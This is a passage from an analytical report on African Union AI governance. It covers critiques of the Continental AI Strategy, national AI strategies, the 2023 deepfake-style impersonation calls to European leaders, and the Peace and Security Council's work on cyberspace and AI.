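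The AU can reply that it needed an agreed policy before it could ask anyone to pay for it. The AI Strategy leaves the details to a later implementation plan and financing strategy. That argument was reasonable in 2024, but it will be much less convincing if the main projects start in 2028 without a published budget.

Critics also disagree about how African the policy is. CIPIT worries that foreign partners will set the agenda, since African countries mostly use technology made elsewhere and often have only a token role in global talks. The AI Strategy itself is inconsistent, because it calls for AI development to depend primarily on African investment yet devotes one of its fifteen action areas to partnerships that would bring in money and expertise from abroad.

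The AI Strategy shows the European Union's influence. Future of Privacy Forum's *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy* notes that the text recommends the EU's AI Act as an example of good practice. Pollicy (2025) attributes similarities between African national strategies partly to the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to become standards elsewhere. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), however, contrasts the AU's emphasis on development and capacity with the EU's sorting of AI systems by risk. This contrast is somewhat overstated, because the AI Strategy also recommends "risk-based" regulation.

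Spiniello focuses more on whether the AU can influence others. She begins with the legal scholar Anu Bradford's account of three digital empires: an American one led by companies, a Chinese one led by the state and a European one based on regulation. Spiniello thinks this account makes other countries seem only to receive foreign rules and technology. She treats the AI Strategy as an example of how African states can agree on priorities before international negotiations reach their final stages. She also recognises that a few powers still control the infrastructure, agendas and concepts, even when many countries take part.

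Spiniello's reading is close to Faki's description of the AI Strategy as an advocacy instrument. But a common position is only a first step. A better test of influence would be whether African states can change the wording of an international agreement or the conduct of a large AI company.

Another complaint is that the text is too general. CIPIT wants specific guidelines for the "local first" principle, under which AI in Africa should address African problems and draw on local talent. The AI Strategy does name agriculture, health and education as the leading sectors, and a document for 55 countries could not reasonably specify each country's projects. But it offers little help to a government that can afford only two or three of the fifteen action areas.

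The AI Strategy's most serious gap is probably its treatment of severe risks. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) examined the AI Strategy together with national policies and found severe gaps in technical capacity and governance. Only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. Co-author Rachel Adams had also contributed to the AI Strategy. The paper proposes an African safety institute, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly AU forum much like the conference already in the AI Strategy.

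*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in national policies, which put opportunity first and treat risk as secondary. It argues that the trade-off between innovation and safety is largely artificial, and that African governments should join global safety forums now because early choices about safeguards may be hard to change later.

The strategy barely mentions loss of control over AI. Giving it a lower priority is justified, because fraud and election disinformation are already harming Africans and few African institutions could test an advanced model for dangerous behaviour. But the strategy should have said more about it, because African hospitals, banks and ministries will depend on models built abroad, and a failure in one of them could affect all these institutions at once. Studying such failures would also cost far less than building the models.

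### Progress by late 2026

Faki left office two months into the first phase. His successor, Youssouf, spoke about AI at the first Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April 2025. In Xinhua's *AU Commission Chief Urges Africa to Mobilize Resources for AI Development*, he sets out the AI Strategy's timetable, with a phase for institutions and fundraising in 2025–2026, a review in 2027 and a phase for projects in 2028–2030.

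Youssouf rejected the claim that African sovereignty over AI is a myth. He called for start-up funding and similar policies across countries, and noted that Africa has only 2–3% of the world's AI talent. He also said the continent had to move forward "with the resources available". His emphasis on jobs and companies was quite different from Faki's ethical warning in Accra.

The implementation plan is difficult to assess. A text about Youssouf carried by the Kenyan site Newstrends describes the AU as already supporting member states through a five-year plan, but it is unclear whether the AU has published the plan or its cost. It is also unclear how much governments and partners have pledged for the AI Strategy and how much they have paid.

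The same uncertainty applies to the ethics board and the advisory board, although the timetable called for an advisory board by the end of 2026. A separate Africa AI Council now exists. Qubit Hub's *Ethical AI Governance for African Policymakers* describes it as a regional body with members from several sectors, meant to strengthen Africa's position in AI.

National strategies are the clearest sign of progress. In July 2024, the AI Strategy listed six countries that had one: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. By September 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had counted fifteen national strategies and policies. The two counts may use different definitions, so the increase is approximate. Fifteen is still little more than a quarter of the AU's members.

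More strategies are in preparation. Gabon was finalising one for 2026–2030 in late November 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*). The East African Community has a draft regional strategy before its ministers (Whitehead, 2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*).

It is uncertain how much of this is due to the AU. Williams (2026), in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*, presents national plans as a way of turning the AU's guidance into action, but Rwanda published its policy in 2023, before the AU's strategy existed. Kenya's strategy fits the description better because it covers the same years as the AU's, 2025 to 2030, and sets the kind of measurable target that the AU's text lacks: more than 100,000 kilometres of optical fibre by 2027. South Africa, one of the continent's largest economies, is still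 at the framework stage.

A few governments are moving from strategies to binding law. Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), report that Kenya and Ethiopia have tabled draft AI laws. Enforcement may be difficult in both. Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* uses the two countries as case studies of the harm weak institutions cause, and recommends that African states set up national bodies to oversee AI.

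## AI as a security matter: the impersonation of Faki and the Peace and Security Council

### The calls of autumn 2023

In September 2023, ten months before ministers approved the AI Strategy, impostors used Faki's name to get video calls with European leaders. According to Global Voices, they first emailed from false addresses, posing as the Commission's deputy chief of staff, and tried to arrange a call with Faki. The request looked ordinary because, as The New Times of Rwanda notes, the Commission often writes to foreign leaders to arrange calls.

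Kaja Kallas, then Estonia's prime minister, accepted. With other Estonian officials present, she discussed the recent coup in Niger, food security and how to counter Russian narratives about the war in Ukraine, according to Africa Briefing's *Estonia’s PM falls victim to deepfake scam involving African Union Chairperson*.

Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, took a similar call on 18 September, the day before she began a round of meetings with African leaders at the UN. Accounts differ on whom she thought she was talking to. A news agency report, MIA's *Italy's Meloni falls for call by Russian prankster duo* (2023), names Azali Assoumani of the Comoros, who chaired the Union that year. But her office, which was in a better position to know, said the impostor had posed as the president of the AU Commission, Faki's post, as The Washington Times (2023) reported.

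Ireland's Leo Varadkar and Germany's vice chancellor, Robert Habeck, also spoke to callers who claimed to represent the AU or its Commission. Neither government said the caller had posed as Faki himself.

Faki's spokesperson, Ebba Kalondo, made the affair public on 13 October. She wrote on X that "pranksters" had made deepfake video calls to several European capitals. She said the AU requested high-level meetings only by note verbale, a formal diplomatic note that the Commission normally sends through a country's embassy in Addis Ababa, and that genuine emails came only from official AU addresses. The AU did not know what the leaders had said, and she left their governments to decide whether to identify themselves.

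The Commission's statement called the emails "phishing", a word for messages that trick people into giving up passwords or other access. There is no public evidence that the impostors wanted anything except the calls.

The rule about diplomatic notes addresses the right weakness. In *Playing Telephone*, a study of hoax calls to national leaders, Walker (2022) found that the security lapses up to then had been mostly procedural. In March 2022, for example, someone claiming to be a Ukrainian embassy aide emailed a British government department. Officials forwarded the message to the Ministry of Defence, and the defence secretary ended up on a video call with an impostor.

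The hoax would probably have failed, however convincing the deepfake, if a European official had asked an embassy in Addis Ababa to confirm the 2023 request. But the AU cannot make other governments check such requests. Global Voices notes that the Commission gave no details of an investigation or of any further protection against deepfakes.

### Who made the calls, and whether they used AI

Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, a Russian duo known as Vovan and Lexus, published recordings of their calls with Meloni, Varadkar and Habeck. Africa Briefing does not name the people who called Kallas. Estonia's State Chancellery suspected pranksters posing as the African Union, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian pranksters manage to organise conversation with Italian PM* (2023). The disguise and the month match those of the Meloni call, so the duo are the most likely to have called Kallas.

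The duo deny working for the Russian state, and the Russian embassy in Dublin told The Irish Times (2023) that there was no reason to suspect official involvement in the Varadkar call. The British government blamed the Russian state for the 2022 calls to its ministers, and EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project on Russian disinformation, regards the duo's calls as part of the Kremlin's influence operations. Walker observes that few of their targets are friends of the Kremlin, but that would be true whether they took orders from it or simply shared its views.

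The calls were useful to Moscow. Meloni spoke of "a lot of fatigue" over the war in Ukraine, according to The Independent's *Russian pranksters trick Irish PM*, and Russian media published her remarks.

It is less clear whether the callers used AI. The AU called the videos deepfakes, and Varadkar's office described his call as a "sophisticated deepfake". OECD's *AI Deepfake Scam Targets African Union Chairperson* (2023), an incident database entry, is a machine-written summary that adds no technical evidence. Neither the AU nor the governments concerned appear to have published an analysis of the images or voices.

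There is a precedent for doubting them. In 2021, politicians in Britain and the Baltic states said they had been deceived by a deepfake of Leonid Volkov, an ally of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The Verge's *‘Deepfake’ that supposedly fooled European politicians was just a look-alike, say pranksters* reports that the duo said they had used a look-alike. Professional hoaxers are unreliable witnesses, but politicians who have been deceived also have a reason to blame advanced technology.

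The published recordings are of little help. Varadkar's office said the duo had doctored his recording and dubbed it in heavily accented English, so it may not show what he saw. Habeck's ministry told the press that technical problems had kept interrupting his call, according to RFE/RL's *Russian Prankster Posing As African Union Leader Reaches German Vice Chancellor*, and a bad connection can hide a poor disguise. Walker also suspects that leaders overestimate how well they know one another and might not notice a slightly different voice.

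The use of AI in the 2023 calls is therefore possible but unproven. The evidence is stronger for 2026, when the duo reportedly cloned the voice of the Ukrainian official Rustem Umerov and deceived someone who knew him. razomua.media's *AI Voiced Umerov, and an Advisor Believed It* calls this the first publicly confirmed case of its kind and reports that the duo had previously relied on forged letters, fake accounts and intermediaries. The OECD's *AI-Driven Deepfake Attack Targets Greek National Security Advisor* (2026) records a similar deception in Greece, so governments now have much less reason to trust a familiar voice than they did in 2023.

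### From emerging technologies to a position on cyberspace

The AU's Peace and Security Council had started discussing misuse of this kind a year before the calls. Its 1097th meeting, on 4 August 2022, dealt with emerging technologies and new media. The African Union's *Communiqué of the 1097th meeting of the PSC* (2022) covers cyberattacks, fake news, terrorists' use of technology, and surveillance and repression. The Council asked the Commission for a comprehensive study of the threats and the policy options, "based on available resources". It also wanted a continental cybersecurity strategy, which the Commission was still preparing in 2025.

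It is unclear whether the Commission ever delivered the study. In March 2025 the research group Amani Africa still described the request for it as one for the Commission to follow up.

The Council had more success with international law. At its 1120th meeting, on 9 November 2022, it said Africa urgently needed a common position on how international law applies to cyberspace. According to the African Union's *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1120.1 (2022)*, the Council asked the AU Commission on International Law, a body of legal experts separate from the AU Commission, to draft it. The AU Commission was to organise consultations and give governments technical support.

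Mohamed Helal, the experts' special rapporteur, submitted a draft in May 2023. A progress report by the African Union (2023) describes a three-part training programme, held online, in Addis Ababa and in New York, which about 200 people attended. Canada funded the programme and helped to organise it.

The Council returned to cybersecurity in April 2023 and again on 24 August, at its 1171st meeting, where it condemned a recent large-scale attack on the Commission's computer systems. The false emails went out only weeks later, though nothing public links them to the attack. The African Union's *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1171 (2023)* also set up a working group of government experts to review Helal's draft by December 2023.

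The group met in Tunisia at the end of November, with German and British funding, and agreed on the last paragraphs on 9 January. The Council unanimously adopted the common position at its 1196th meeting, on 29 January 2024. This chronology comes from Helal's *The Common African Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*, published on EJIL: Talk!. Helal is not a neutral source because he is describing his own project, but the communiqués support his chronology.

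The common position has eleven sections, on subjects such as sovereignty, intervention, the use of force and the attribution of an attack to a state. It treats any unauthorised access by one state to computer systems on another's territory as unlawful. If China took data from servers in Addis Ababa without permission, as Le Monde reported in 2018, it would have violated Ethiopia's sovereignty under this rule. The common position also holds that a cyber operation may count as a use of force if it destroys or permanently disables critical infrastructure.

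The text creates no new obligations. It matters legally as evidence of *opinio juris*, what states believe the law already requires, which helps shape customary international law. The rule on access is a strong claim because lawyers disagree about whether international law forbids espionage. Digital Watch's *African Union submits position on international law to OEWG* reports that the AU submitted the position to the UN working group on the security of information technology.

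The position would not easily cover the hoax calls. The callers apparently persuaded officials to let them in rather than breaking into a computer. Estonia or Italy would also first have to show that Russia was responsible for the calls.

### The Council's sessions on AI

The Council held its first session devoted to AI, its 1214th meeting, on 13 June 2024, the day the communications ministers finished endorsing the AI Strategy. The session was part of the celebrations for the Council's twentieth anniversary. Abou-Zeid spoke, as did Bankole Adeoye, the commissioner for political affairs, peace and security. The communiqué does not list Faki among the speakers, nor do those of the August 2022, November 2022 and August 2023 meetings.

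The African Union's *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)* asked the Commission for a comprehensive study of AI's effects on peace, security, democracy and development, and for a common African position on the same subject. The Council also wanted frameworks to oversee AI in military operations, and AI tools to counter disinformation and cyberattacks. The Commission was also to use AI in mediation and in early warning, the monitoring of events for signs that a conflict is about to break out.

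The Council also asked the Commission to set up an advisory group that would propose ways of governing AI, including its military uses, and report every six months. It asked the special rapporteur to prepare a common position on how international humanitarian law, which limits conduct in war, applies to AI in armed conflict. The Council attached no budget to any of these requests.

The advisory group took nine months to set up. According to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025), Adeoye's department issued its terms of reference in February 2025 and the group first met on 6 March, in Faki's last days in office. The group includes experts from Africa's five regions, AU officials, and partners from the UN and a network of think tanks. Amani Africa regards it as the expert group on peace and security that the AI Strategy had proposed.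 Its members serve for four years, according to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*.

The Council held its second session on AI, its 1267th meeting, on 20 March 2025, a week after Faki left office. Foreign ministers met by videoconference under Morocco's chairmanship, and eight of the Council's fifteen members took part. The Moroccan Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it the first AU meeting on AI at ministerial level, although communications ministers had already worked on the AI Strategy.

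Youssouf was more hopeful about AI than Faki had been in Accra. He told the ministers that early-warning systems could search social media, satellite images and economic data for rising tension, and that AI could help mediators map each side's grievances and help trace terrorist groups' money. But he warned that these groups were already using AI, and that deepfakes could impersonate political figures "to create confusion and unrest". He did not mention that impostors had posed as Faki, his predecessor, eighteen months earlier.

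He proposed that governments develop strong AI regulations, cooperate more closely, train people and monitor AI's effects on society. He wanted the advisory group to help, particularly with regulation. He named no African government or AU office already using the systems he described, so his account is better evidence of the Commission's hopes than of what AI had achieved.

At a third session, on 16 April 2026, the Council noted progress on a policy brief by the advisory group and asked the Commission to speed up work on the study and the common position, according to the African Union's *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)*. Both were still unfinished after 22 months, and it is unclear whether the Commission has completed either since.

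The communiqué does not mention the separate position on AI and the law of war. The Council endorsed "meaningful human control" but did not define it. Governments could agree to those words while disagreeing about whether a commander must approve each target or only switch the weapon on. A common African position could settle that question for the continent.

The Council also asked the Commission to speed up the creation of an African fund for AI and explore a centre of excellence, both of which resemble proposals in the AI Strategy. Ministers supported industrial policies that include data localisation and the disclosure of source code. The position on localisation clearly departs from the Data Policy Framework, which discourages broad localisation, and the Council did not explain how to reconcile the two. Amani Africa's *From Optimism to AI Realism* describes the session as strategically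 ambitious.

### Whether anyone carries out the Council's decisions

In his farewell address, Faki said that the Council's decisions sometimes contradicted the AU's principles and that, when they did not, they often remained "lettres mortes" (dead letters). He blamed member states for treating the decisions casually and regional blocs for interpreting subsidiarity to suit themselves. He was thinking mainly of conflicts and coups. He argued that the AU should either abandon its rules against unconstitutional changes of government or apply them seriously, even if it had to revise them first.

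The Council's work on technology only partly supports him. The common position on cyberspace was adopted less than fifteen months after it was requested, a few weeks past its deadline. It had a narrow subject, a single drafter and a deadline before the next Assembly, and it did not require governments to spend money. The requests on AI were much broader, and most had no deadline.

Another difference was that Canada, Germany and Britain helped pay for the cyberspace position. The Council's clearest success in this field therefore depended on the outside funding that Faki considered a threat to the AU's independence. He might have replied that this supported his argument, since African governments had not given the Commission enough money to do such work alone.

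Still, his criticism of member states does not fully explain the delay on AI. The Commission is responsible for the overdue study and common position, and Faki led it for the first nine months after the Council requested them. Governments' reluctance to pay may have slowed the work, but a study does not require 55 governments to change their laws.

The case against member states is stronger on the Malabo Convention. The Council urged them to ratify it in August 2022, August 2023 and June 2024, but only sixteen had done so by July 2024. The Council has at least recognised the general problem of getting its decisions carried out. According to Amani Africa's *March monthly Digest 2025* (2025), it turned an induction for new members, planned for the days after the second AI session, into a workshop on the subject.
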